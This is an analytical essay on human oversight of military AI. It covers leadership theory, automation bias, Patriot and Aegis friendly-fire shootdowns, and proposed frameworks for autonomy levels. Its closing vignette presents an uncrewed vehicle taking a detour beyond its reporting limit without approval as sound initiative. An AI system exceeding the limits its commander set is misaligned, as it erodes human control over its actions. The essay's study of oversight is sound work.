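# Adaptive leadership frameworks for human oversight of military AI

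## What a leadership framework for AI-enabled command has to settle

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, propose targets and draft plans, and some weapons can select and attack a target without further orders. A leadership framework for AI-enabled command sets out who decides, who supervises and who answers for the result when a command uses such tools, along with the training and checks that support this. Officers and officials have written parts of such a framework into weapons directives, command manuals and staff reforms, and units at war have improvised other parts, but no single doctrine has that name.

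*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a situation that a leadership framework has to cover. Buildings and heat signatures crowd a targeting screen, and the aircraft overhead will run short of fuel within minutes. Then an AI system highlights one building, and the commander's choice narrows to that building. The commander still formally decides, but Talbert argues that the software's filtering has already determined much of the decision, because the commander never saw the options it removed. According to Talbert, existing doctrine covers who may decide and how authority passes down the chain, but not how options reach the commander.

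### Command, control and the work of a staff

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the manual on how the service commands its forces, distinguishes command from control, which people often confuse. Command is the authority that a commander lawfully holds over subordinates by rank or assignment, and only a person can hold it, not a headquarters. Control is the regulation of forces so that they carry out the commander's intent, and it involves measurable things such as movement rates, supply consumption and the effects of weapons. Software clearly has a place in control but, at least on this definition, none in command.

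Much of the work of control falls to a commander's staff, the officers who gather information and turn the commander's guidance into orders. Cojocar (2011), in *Adaptive Leadership in the Military Decision Making Process*, describes how a US Army staff receives and analyses a mission, develops several courses of action (possible plans), tests each one against the enemy's likely responses, and compares them so that the commander can choose. In an account from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the commander frames the problem, defines the end state and accepts the risk, while the staff does the supporting work, which AI can help with. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes one such aid, COA-GPT, which Army researchers built to generate and compare options for planners.

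That line is sensible, but Talbert's scene crosses it, because whoever prepares the options shapes the choice. Human staffs do this too. Cojocar complains that when a commander asks for a third course of action, the staff often spends little time on it and produces a throw-away. Filtering is therefore not new, but AI makes it faster and, with many systems, makes it harder to ask why, whereas a commander can ask an intelligence officer what happened to the other buildings.

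### Delegating to people and delegating to machines

Armies already have an established way to delegate decisions, called mission command. The superior states the purpose and the limits, and subordinates choose how to act. The U.S. Army traces the idea to the Prussian practice of *Auftragstaktik* and to the view of Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, that no plan holds with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Superiors convey the purpose through the commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation must achieve and why. In April 1864, Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman that he wanted Joseph Johnston's army broken up and the enemy's war resources damaged, and left the method to Sherman. Sherman replied with a plan that showed he had understood. If circumstances change and such a plan no longer fits, the Army expects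 the subordinate to depart from it and serve the intent.

The Army tells commanders to keep reassessing how much freedom to give subordinates. An air assault, for example, needs tighter control than a pursuit because many units must act together. Commanders are to weigh the level of risk, the legal and ethical ambiguity of the situation, the unit's training and the trust between the people involved. This is already an adaptive scheme for dividing decisions among humans, and some may want to extend it to machines by treating an AI system as another subordinate.

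The extension fails in a few places. The trust the Army has in mind grows out of shared experience and a common education. A program may keep applying its parameters after an order has outlived its purpose, which a lieutenant can recognize. The Army also holds that commanders can delegate authority but never responsibility, and that subordinates answer to them for how they use the authority they receive. A machine cannot answer to a commander in this way. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* acknowledges that people also make mistakes and break laws, and that the public may be irrational in forgiving a human error sooner than a machine's. Still, a court can convict and punish a commander but not a robot, and the article treats the demand that someone be held accountable as valid on legal and philosophical grounds. It therefore calls for means of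 intervention, criteria for aborting an action and a clear division between human and machine authority.

### From finding a target to striking it

The sharpest disputes concern the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. For targets that appear at short notice, US forces use six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means establish where the target is, and "target" means choose a weapon and get approval.

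AI enters this cycle in two forms, which lawyers and officials treat differently. An AI decision-support system sorts information, proposes targets or suggests plans, and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, as the US directive on such weapons defines it, can select and engage targets once activated, without further action by an operator. A human "in the loop" must approve each engagement, while a human "on the loop" watches the system and can stop it, so the engagement goes ahead if that person does nothing.

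Commanders who use decision support tend to stress that the person remains in charge. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, who wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI tools could reduce hours or days of work to seconds. Both claims can be true, but they are in tension, because if preparation takes seconds and approval takes minutes, the person becomes the slowest part of the process and will feel pressure to hurry. The pressure is greater near the front. The Jerusalem Post contrasts headquarters, where AI supports thinking, with the tactical edge, where a drone that has detected a target often has only seconds and cannot always wait for an operator.

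### What haste does to review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* cites studies in which operators under high pressure followed algorithmic recommendations without critical review, and it predicts that junior tactical leaders will do this more as they grow more confident in the systems. This blurs the boundary between supporting a decision and automating it, whatever the system's official category.

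A little arithmetic shows why this matters for the design of a command. The numbers here are an illustration and describe no real system. Let N be the number of recommendations, e the share of them that are wrong, and d the share of the wrong ones that the human reviewer catches. Then:

Wrongful approvals = N × e × (1 − d)

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, a tenth of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. The reviewer then wrongly approves 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 recommendations. If the system makes 2,000 recommendations in the same time, and the rushed reviewer catches only a quarter of the errors, wrongful approvals triple to 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 150, even though the system is just as accurate and a human still reviews every recommendation.

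Even if the faster system made half as many errors per recommendation, 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.75 = 75 errors would get past the reviewer, still more than the original 50. If the error rate stayed the same, the reviewer would have to catch three quarters of the errors while working twice as fast to bring the number back to 50.

The formula assumes e and d are independent, which they probably are not, since an officer who has watched a system be right for weeks has less reason to look hard at the next recommendation. It counts every wrong approval alike, whether the strike hits an empty shed or a family. It also leaves out Talbert's worry about the options that never appeared. Still, it shows that knowing a human approves each strike is not enough to judge how often the procedure works, which depends on d, and so on time, information and training.

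### Where "adaptive leadership" comes from

Ronald Heifetz, a co-founder of the Center for Public Leadership at Harvard's Kennedy School, based his theory of leadership on the difference between technical and adaptive problems. Existing know-how can solve a technical problem. *Adaptive Work* (Heifetz, 2010) gives the example of an infection that a doctor diagnoses and treats. An adaptive challenge is beyond current expertise because the people involved have to change. A patient with heart disease may need to eat differently, exercise and stop smoking, and no doctor can do these things for the patient. The classic error is to mistake an adaptive challenge for a technical one. People then wait for someone in authority to supply the answer. That person guesses, and when the guess fails, people look for a new boss.

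Heifetz distinguishes leadership from authority. He defines leadership as getting people to face a problem, run experiments, and work out which of their habits are worth keeping and which they can give up. *The Work of Leadership*, by Heifetz and Laurie, applies this idea to management and advises managers to give the work back to employees and protect subordinates who raise warnings.

AI in a command post presents both technical problems, such as a slow data link, and adaptive ones, such as getting officers to doubt a screen that is usually right and their superiors to accept the delay. But parts of the theory fit an army badly. Heifetz wants responsibility to move from those in authority to everyone with a stake, while the US Army holds commanders solely responsible for what their subordinates do. The two positions are compatible only if solving the problem, which a commander can share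 widely, is kept separate from answering for a strike. Adaptive work is also slow. Heifetz's example is Moses, who needed forty years to bring his people out of the mentality of slavery. Such work can't be done with minutes of fuel left, so it has to happen beforehand, in training and in the writing of rules, and afterwards, when a unit examines what went wrong.

Heifetz also insists on asking what a group is adapting to, and for what purpose. A command that drops its checks to keep pace with an enemy has adapted in the everyday sense, but it has adapted in Heifetz's sense only if its members faced the question of what the checks protected and judged that they could give up that protection.

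A later school used the term differently. *Complexity Leadership Theory* (Uhl-Bien, Marion and McKelvey, 2007) starts from complex adaptive systems, which are networks of interdependent agents whose joint behaviour nobody can work out from the parts alone. The paper describes three kinds of leadership. Administrative leadership is the formal planning and coordination that a hierarchy does. Adaptive leadership is the informal interaction from which new ideas emerge, and it belongs to no one person. Enabling leadership creates the conditions for that interaction and connects it to the hierarchy, which stays in place.

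Haller (2025), in *Complexity Leadership in Military Command and Control*, applies complexity leadership to armies that face drones and AI-enabled analysis. Haller, an instructor at the US Army's staff college, argues that commanders should set boundaries through intent, authorities, limitations and risk tolerance, and let subordinates find solutions within them. The argument is conceptual and not backed by a trial, and much of it restates mission command, as Haller partly acknowledges. Its emphasis on boundaries is still useful, because a commander can limit a machine by place, time and type of target, while creating shared understanding with it is much harder.

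### How soldiers took the idea up

Officers have attended the Harvard courses that Heifetz teaches with Marty Linsky, and The Strategy Bridge's *Adaptive Leadership and the Warfighter* finds some influence of their ideas in the Army's planning manual. Sources disagree about how deep the influence goes. Cojocar wrote in 2011 that Army leaders had accepted adaptive leadership as a practice. Richardson's *Real Leadership and the U.S. Army*, published the same year, argued that the Army praised adaptability while its culture favored control and stability and was averse to risk. From the Green Notebook's *Adaptive Problem Solving* (2024) counted more than 64 uses of "adapt" in the Army's leadership manual but found no effective definition.

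Richardson draws his evidence from the 750-soldier cavalry squadron he commanded in north-west Baghdad in 2008 and 2009. American units had become good at defeating roadside bombs, so insurgents switched to an armour-piercing grenade, which they threw from 10 to 30 metres away. The first attack, in October 2008, did little damage, and everyone dismissed it as an anomaly. Later attacks maimed soldiers and killed a civilian employee of the Defense Department. Richardson responded with what had worked before: stricter drills, midnight raids on suspects, and a threat to cut off money for local projects. Two quiet weeks followed, and then another grenade severely wounded a gunner whose crew had followed every procedure.

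Richardson only then brought together twelve members of the command, from staff sergeant to major, and put the problem to them. He had chosen them for their record of invention, with little regard to rank. He reports that the squadron went on to defeat the threat. This is one commander's account of his own unit, with no comparison case, though he is harder on himself than such authors usually are. It bears on AI because the squadron's routines had developed over years of facing a different threat, and a model trained on data from those years could share the weakness. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* likewise warns that systems that rely on historical data may narrow a commander's reading of the situation.

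Recent writers have explicitly linked adaptive leadership to military AI. In *Adaptive Military Leadership in the Digital Age*, Akturan, Albayrak and Arslan (2025) use Heifetz's ideas to examine what officers need in a war of AI, cyber conflict and autonomous systems. Rosemary Vogt, an independent consultant on AI literacy, called for "adaptive leadership frameworks that balance technological advantage with human oversight" in Defence Report in November 2025. This is a recommendation, and no armed force has adopted it as doctrine.

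Under the article's proposed framework, policy would define when human authorisation is mandatory and who is accountable when a system produces an unintended outcome. Officers would practise supervising AI under operational pressure, and liaison officers might link technical specialists with commanders. Forces would begin with AI that supports human decisions, move on to semi-autonomous systems under supervision, and consider more autonomy only after safety measures had proved effective in operational testing. Vogt does not say who would judge that a stage is complete, or what would send a force back to an earlier one. The term "balance" also obscures the main difficulty, because in the arithmetic above, effective review takes up time that extra speed would save.

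### Five questions

A weapon's operating modes, a national policy and a wartime targeting cell look very different, but anyone who wants to compare them as leadership frameworks can put the same questions to each:

1. Which decisions does the scheme reserve to humans?
2. Who may change the division between humans and machines, and on what trigger?
3. How much time and information does the human have?
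4. Who answers for the result?
5. How do people learn the scheme, and who checks and revises it?

The answers depend on one another. Requiring a human to decide on every strike achieves little if that person has ten seconds to decide and sees only one highlighted box. A commander can also be legally accountable for a result without having had a real chance to prevent it. In that case, the scheme assigns blame without adding any control.

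The trigger is the part that writers most often leave vague. For human subordinates, the Army's manual names conditions that call for closer or looser supervision. A framework for machines needs its own conditions, perhaps a rise in false alarms, a lost data link or a move into a crowded city, and a named person with the authority to act on them. Checking must be just as deliberate. No command can learn its own d by watching approvals, because the errors that a reviewer misses look exactly like correct recommendations until someone investigates. One way to measure d is to insert known errors among the recommendations during exercises and count how many the reviewers stop.

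## Patriot and Aegis: two air defence systems with automatic firing modes

Since the 1980s, the American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis have let people choose how much of a firing decision to leave to a computer. Patriot is the US Army's land-based system of radars and missile launchers, and Aegis is the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them and guide interceptors towards those that count as threats. Engineers write the classification rules in advance, so neither is a learning system.

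### Who sets the mode

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two systems' modes. A "track" here is the radar's running record of one object.

| Task | Patriot | Aegis | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify by hand | Manual identification | Manual identification | Labels each track friend, unknown or hostile |
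| Identify by rule | Automatic identification | Identification doctrines | Watches the labels |
| Pick out threats | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM | Orders each launch |
| Fire | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special | Can halt an engagement |

An Aegis "doctrine" is a preset rule, and a crew can activate the identification doctrines singly or together. Patriot's automatic mode is cruder. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for more than 35 years, calls it mostly all-or-nothing in *Patriot Wars* (2017), with few points where an operator can influence an engagement.

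The Army set Patriot's mode largely through written guidance. When units received the system in 1984, the Army told them not to use automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and Patriot worked in lower, more crowded air where mistakes were more likely. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast and complex for a person to manage step by step. By 2002, Army guidance had made automatic mode the default. Commanders above the battery could hold launchers back, and the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, could withhold permission to fire.

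On a ship, the captain seems to hold most of this authority. Before the 1988 shootdown described below, the captain of the cruiser Vincennes had rearranged his air defence team for the Persian Gulf, and he made the firing decision himself after getting permission from his superiors.

### The Tornado, March 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and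 they fired, killing both men in the Tornado. Classification to impact took three minutes, according to The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, an article in an Australian Army journal.

The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending jet with no IFF reply met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not query the jet on the second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery was also still waiting for its communications equipment from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

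The RAF board of inquiry named all of these as contributory factors, along with the rules of engagement, the aircraft's routing and the Patriot crew's training. The crew had obeyed the rules. The board judged that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained them to fire early and to trust the system.

### The F/A-18, April 2003

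Commanders responded by keeping Patriot units in automatic mode but putting their launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley infers that they wanted a second look before firing.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". By Hawley's account, he meant only to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed while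 flying back to his carrier.

The standby order was a reasonable adaptation, but it created a hidden risk by moving the human decision from the launch itself to the readiness command. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. After that command, the only remedy was to abort the missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted it, which Hawley considers hindsight bias.

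The Air Force then barred Patriot from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that approval. In Hawley's view, the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and luckily Iraq fired no more missiles. Within weeks, the Army and Air Force had gone from relying too heavily on the system to restricting it so tightly that it could hardly do its job. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

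### What the inquiries blamed

US Central Command took more than 20 months to publish a summary of the investigation into the F/A-18 shootdown. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators found two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated launch procedures, but that the summary did not explain why the mistake happened. Hawley maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. White's father, an Air Force veteran, told Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

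The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, identified problems beyond the crews' actions. It found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that Patriot batteries often operated nearly alone, with little information from other air defence systems. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating was poorly suited to this war, in which the system engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, all or nearly all successfully, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

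Those figures show how a system can be both accurate and dangerous. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one per 20,500, but Patriot made only 11 engagements against missiles and supposed missiles, and 2 of the 11, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 2 in 902, or about one in 450. The right mode therefore depends on the mix of friends and enemies in the sky as well as on the machine. The Army had prepared for a heavy missile attack that never came. The board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training.

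### Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civil aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how an operator queried the contact and got one reply in a military IFF mode, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had aimed the query at the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow the airliner. He announced that the contact was an F-14, and the crew kept that identification.

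Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing, but a petty officer reported that it was descending and kept repeating this as it came closer, eventually shouting. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the report on without checking his display. Captain Will Rogers had known of the contact for about four minutes, but he was occupied with the gunboats and had less than a minute to make the final decision. He fired when the airliner was about nine miles away and above 13,000 feet. All 290 people aboard died.

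Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested that "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject data that do not fit their expectations, could explain the false report that the airliner was descending. Ding puts more weight on the display, which had no indicator of climb or descent, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in the middle of a battle. An engineer at the contractor had pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s without success. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US aircraft that was landing, so anyone who asked about the old number would have heard that the aircraft was descending. The head of Central Command thought the false report might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive but still asked for a display of ascent and descent.

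The 1988 investigation does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. In endorsing the investigation, the chairman wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement. The sensors measured the altitude correctly, but the crew misidentified the aircraft.

Trust in Aegis did play a part, but on another ship. Commander David Carlson of the frigate Sides watched the same contact climb and judged it to be an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he assumed that Vincennes had better information because it had Aegis.

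### Does organisation explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy used similar systems in very different ways. The Army made automatic mode the default, trained crews through rote drills, and came out of the 1991 war with great faith in Patriot. Its operators developed automation bias, and in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the wrong target while Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and taught them that the equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes incident as proof that this approach also carries risks.

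The argument's claims about the Army are well supported. Hawley reports that the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after 1991, although he had warned in a 1992 paper about the problems that later appeared in Iraq. An Army general asked him afterwards how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that any automated system becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew is badly trained.

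The contrast with the Navy is much weaker. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after Vincennes, so the disaster may have prompted its caution. Under the same passage, sailors must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct IFF reply does not come, which is how the Patriot crew reasoned about the Tornado.

Two Patriot shootdowns in one war and one Aegis shootdown in 1988 are also far too few to compare, particularly without a count of how often Aegis crews faced similar choices. The conditions differed too. A Patriot battery had poor communications and was defending against ballistic missiles, while Vincennes had a full combat centre and was fighting boats.

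A newer case weakens the contrast further. In December 2024, a month after the study appeared, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The ship's IFF and its Link 16 data link, which shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been failing for weeks. The sailors' training had stressed that equipment fails, but *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) quotes the investigators on the crew's "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

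The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong, but also found that people at several levels could have prevented it. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its carrier group, and the Navy has since put more than $55 million into correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Navy relieved the captain. The fleet commander wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

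Ding offers a rival explanation that covers both services. He argues that contractors built the software with little input from its users, and that by the time operators could point out faults, it was too late or too expensive to fix them. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in training. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had. The RAF board's finding about delay weakens this last point, since a crew trained to wait would probably not have shot down the Tornado. Organisation therefore seems to have been a cause within the Army, but the evidence does not show that the Navy had found a safer way to command.

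### What carries over to learning systems

The calculation about friends and enemies applies to any classifier, whether engineers wrote its rules or it learned them from data. So does the lesson of the standby launchers, that if commanders change what a machine may do by itself, everyone who gives orders has to know which orders now release a weapon. Hawley's advice that crews should train on hard cases and learn from experience when to trust the system also applies, but with a complication.

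Such experience is useful only while the system stays the same. A retrained model may make fewer errors overall but more on, say, descending aircraft with no IFF reply, and a crew's months of watching the old version would give no warning of this. Aegis is already heading towards a mild form of this problem. Gettysburg had the latest version, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), and Ding notes that the Navy is moving Aegis towards more continuous software development. Faults may get fixed sooner, but crews will have less time to learn how each version behaves.

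Leaving software unchanged also carries risks. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot grew worse the longer the computer ran, and a battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists had already written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without a restart.

The ability to find the faulty rule afterwards carries over least to neural networks. The RAF board could examine Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad for the threat from Iraq. A neural network has no list of criteria to examine, so investigators would have to test it on many examples and infer what it responds to.

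*Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) calls for certification before the military awards a contract, on the grounds that operators cannot repair brittle or opaque designs later. Patriot's history supports the point about design. But if developers keep retraining a model, a single certificate would soon apply only to a version no longer in use. Kahn and colleagues recommend revising policies as the technology changes and, where appropriate, requalifying users. A command could go further by rerunning a fixed set of hard cases after every update, including a false missile track and a descending jet with a dead transponder, and barring automatic fire until the new version passes. The crew would need the same test, because in semi-automatic mode an operator who trusts the system's wrong label for a target will still approve the launch.

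## Four proposed models for dividing judgement between commanders and machines

Patriot and Aegis crews choose among a few firing modes built into the equipment. An AI system that predicts enemy moves or drafts plans may have no such modes, so a commander needs another way to decide how much judgement to hand over. Writers in the United States, Estonia and Australia proposed four ways to do this between late 2025 and April 2026. The proposals are abstract, so applying all four to the same decision makes their differences easier to see.

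A hypothetical brigade holds a river line with one crossing in the north and another in the south. Its reserve, a single battalion, waits between them. At midnight, an AI system that analyses drone video, radio intercepts and supply traffic estimates a 60 per cent chance of an attack on the northern crossing before dawn. The battalion needs three hours to get there. Drones could hit it on the road, and once in the north it would be too far away to help in the south.

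The prediction does not settle the matter. Let p be the probability of a northern attack, L the loss if that attack comes and the reserve has stayed put, and C the loss if the reserve goes north and the attack does not come there. Then:

Move the reserve if p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

If L is three times C, the brigade should move when p is above 25 per cent, so 60 per cent is enough. If C is three times L, it should wait for 75 per cent, so 60 per cent is too low. The software supplies p, but the values of L and C depend on what the brigade is there to protect and what its commander is willing to lose. The formula leaves out half-measures, such as sending one company or flying another drone over the far bank, but it separates estimating p from setting L and C, and the four models divide these two tasks in different ways.

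### Five levels of autonomy

In *Losing the Loop*, a pair of essays for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) sort AI systems by how far human judgement has moved from the moment of action.

| Level | Machine's role | Human's role | Named risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Overconfidence in the output | Interpret and validate the output |
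| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes courses of action | Keeps primary authority, with structured reliance on AI | Fewer options in view, early bias | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks, adjusts within parameters | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring, machine action becomes normal | Set intervention points, enforced reviews |
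| 4. Conditional | Selects and executes actions within defined missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Responsibility spreads across the system's life cycle | Built-in ethical constraints and accountability |
| 5. High | Directs itself and adapts in complex settings | Oversees strategy, away from the action | Unclear attribution, escalation, loss of command clarity | Institutional control, testing before deployment, doctrinal limits |

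For the brigade, at level 1 the system reports its 60 per cent estimate and officers check the video it is based on. At level 2 it also ranks "move now" above "wait". At level 3 the commander orders the move and the system reroutes the columns among approved roads. At level 4 the system itself sends the battalion once p passes a threshold that the brigade set before the night began by choosing values for L and C. At level 5 it could work out its own use for the reserve, perhaps a counterattack nobody had planned.

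The table is useful because it ties each level to a specific kind of failure. A brigade that worries only about a machine acting alone could miss the level 2 problem, where the commander makes every decision but sees only ranked options. Annett and Giordano say that early intelligence systems have already narrowed what people consider before any review begins, though they give no example.

Their definition of meaningful involvement is looser than the table. It requires an ability to understand, challenge or override the machine's output "at the point of decision or through upstream design authority". Because either is enough, an engineer who set the limits a year earlier would satisfy the definition, even if nobody in the brigade could stop the battalion from leaving.

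Annett and Giordano also propose a scheme called Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, with compulsory human checkpoints at defined thresholds of escalation, transparent outputs, and decision logs that others can audit. The level of autonomy can change with mission and risk. High-risk situations call for more human involvement, while urgent ones can use more autonomy with safeguards. The reserve decision is both risky and urgent, and they give no rule for whether risk or urgency should take priority.

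A brigade would also have trouble saying which level it was on, because the level could differ from task to task. On the same night, it might let software retask its drones unsupervised (level 4), accept the software's ranking of plans (level 2) and leave every decision to fire to humans. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI, points out that people who talk about a human in the loop often fail to say which loop they mean, and that human involvement can change during an operation.

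### Three patterns from a workshop in Tartu

*Educating Tomorrow's Leaders* (Combes, 2025) divides the work by type of task, without levels. It reports on a workshop that the Baltic Defence College held in Tartu, Estonia, on 18 and 19 February 2025, and describes three patterns of cooperation.

In the first model, strategic sense-making, AI finds patterns and people decide what they mean. For example, AI might detect that enemy radio traffic opposite the northern crossing has changed. According to the participants, this could indicate preparation for an attack, deception, a technical fault or routine activity, and telling these apart takes knowledge of the context. In the second model, ethical responsibility, AI produces options quickly and people judge whether each is lawful, proportionate and in line with the purpose. For the reserve, that includes asking whether civilians are using the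 same road. In the third model, adaptive command, the commander sets an objective, such as holding both crossings until dawn, and AI monitors for changes that might affect it. The commander then decides whether to persist, adapt or start again.

All three patterns rest on the US Army manual's distinction between command and control. Combes reports that participants in the decision-making session arrived at this distinction themselves and immediately agreed that humans keep command while AI assists with control.

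The second pattern is the weak point. Combes cites an exercise in which planning teams with AI produced three times as many variants of a plan as teams without it in the same time. If a brigade staff has an hour to judge nine plans instead of three, the time for each falls from 20 minutes to less than seven. Combes sees the danger and wants military schools to teach faster ethical reasoning, but a commander could also ask the machine for fewer plans.

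The workshop provides thin evidence. Six military schools, three defence ministries and four NATO bodies took part, but Combes does not say how many people attended. Participants heard expert talks, then raised questions, more than forty in the first session alone, before proposing answers. This is a reasonable way to find out what practitioners worry about, but it does not measure whether a staff that follows the patterns makes better decisions. Combes acknowledges this and calls for repeat studies elsewhere and for research over several years with operational outcomes. The college planned a second workshop for February 2026.

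An AI assistant built on Anthropic's Claude also helped design the sessions, picked out themes as people spoke and analysed the results. Combes counts the agreement between two working groups, which used different methods, as a cross-check. But the same assistant helped find the common themes in both, which weakens the check. Combes also argues that using AI to research and write the article validated the patterns. That shows at most that an author can work this way at a desk, with no enemy trying to mislead the software. Combes uses the Ukrainian and Israeli cases, which come from published accounts, as illustrations.

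Participants wanted AI systems to earn trust as a new colleague would, through training, exercises and certification. For critical functions, they preferred rule-based systems to opaque ones. This preference is understandable, but the Patriot system was rule-based and still misclassified a British jet as a missile.

### Commanding a machine as a subordinate

Combes suggests that mission command can extend to AI systems under human oversight. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) try to show how in *Meaningful Human Command*. They want to replace meaningful human control, a standard under which people keep real understanding of a system's actions and real influence over them. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) wants the US Department of Defense to apply that standard to AI.

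Hepworth and colleagues object that supervision needs a data link, which an enemy can jam, and that waiting for a person loses the speed that made the machine attractive. They add that armies already assign responsibility through command, so a commander should use mission command with a machine as with a human subordinate. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who used it more specifically for directives written in advance that list what a system may do in given situations. She modelled these on the instructions patients leave about their medical care.

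Hepworth and colleagues test the fit by taking six principles common in Western mission command doctrine and revising an assessment Robert Bunker made in 2020 for the Association of the United States Army. The last column below applies each principle to the brigade.

| Principle | Can a machine meet it? Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | The reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | The commander may have confidence in the system, which cannot return it |
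| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence | It holds a model of the crossings, roads and limits |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | It weighs options against "hold both crossings until dawn" |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | It receives the task and chooses the route |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | It sends one company early if the signs grow stronger |
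| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It estimates the losses on each road |

Four answers have changed from "yes and no" to "yes", largely because of a fictional story in which a commander under fire sends an unconscious soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the partly covered one. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches surgery alive.

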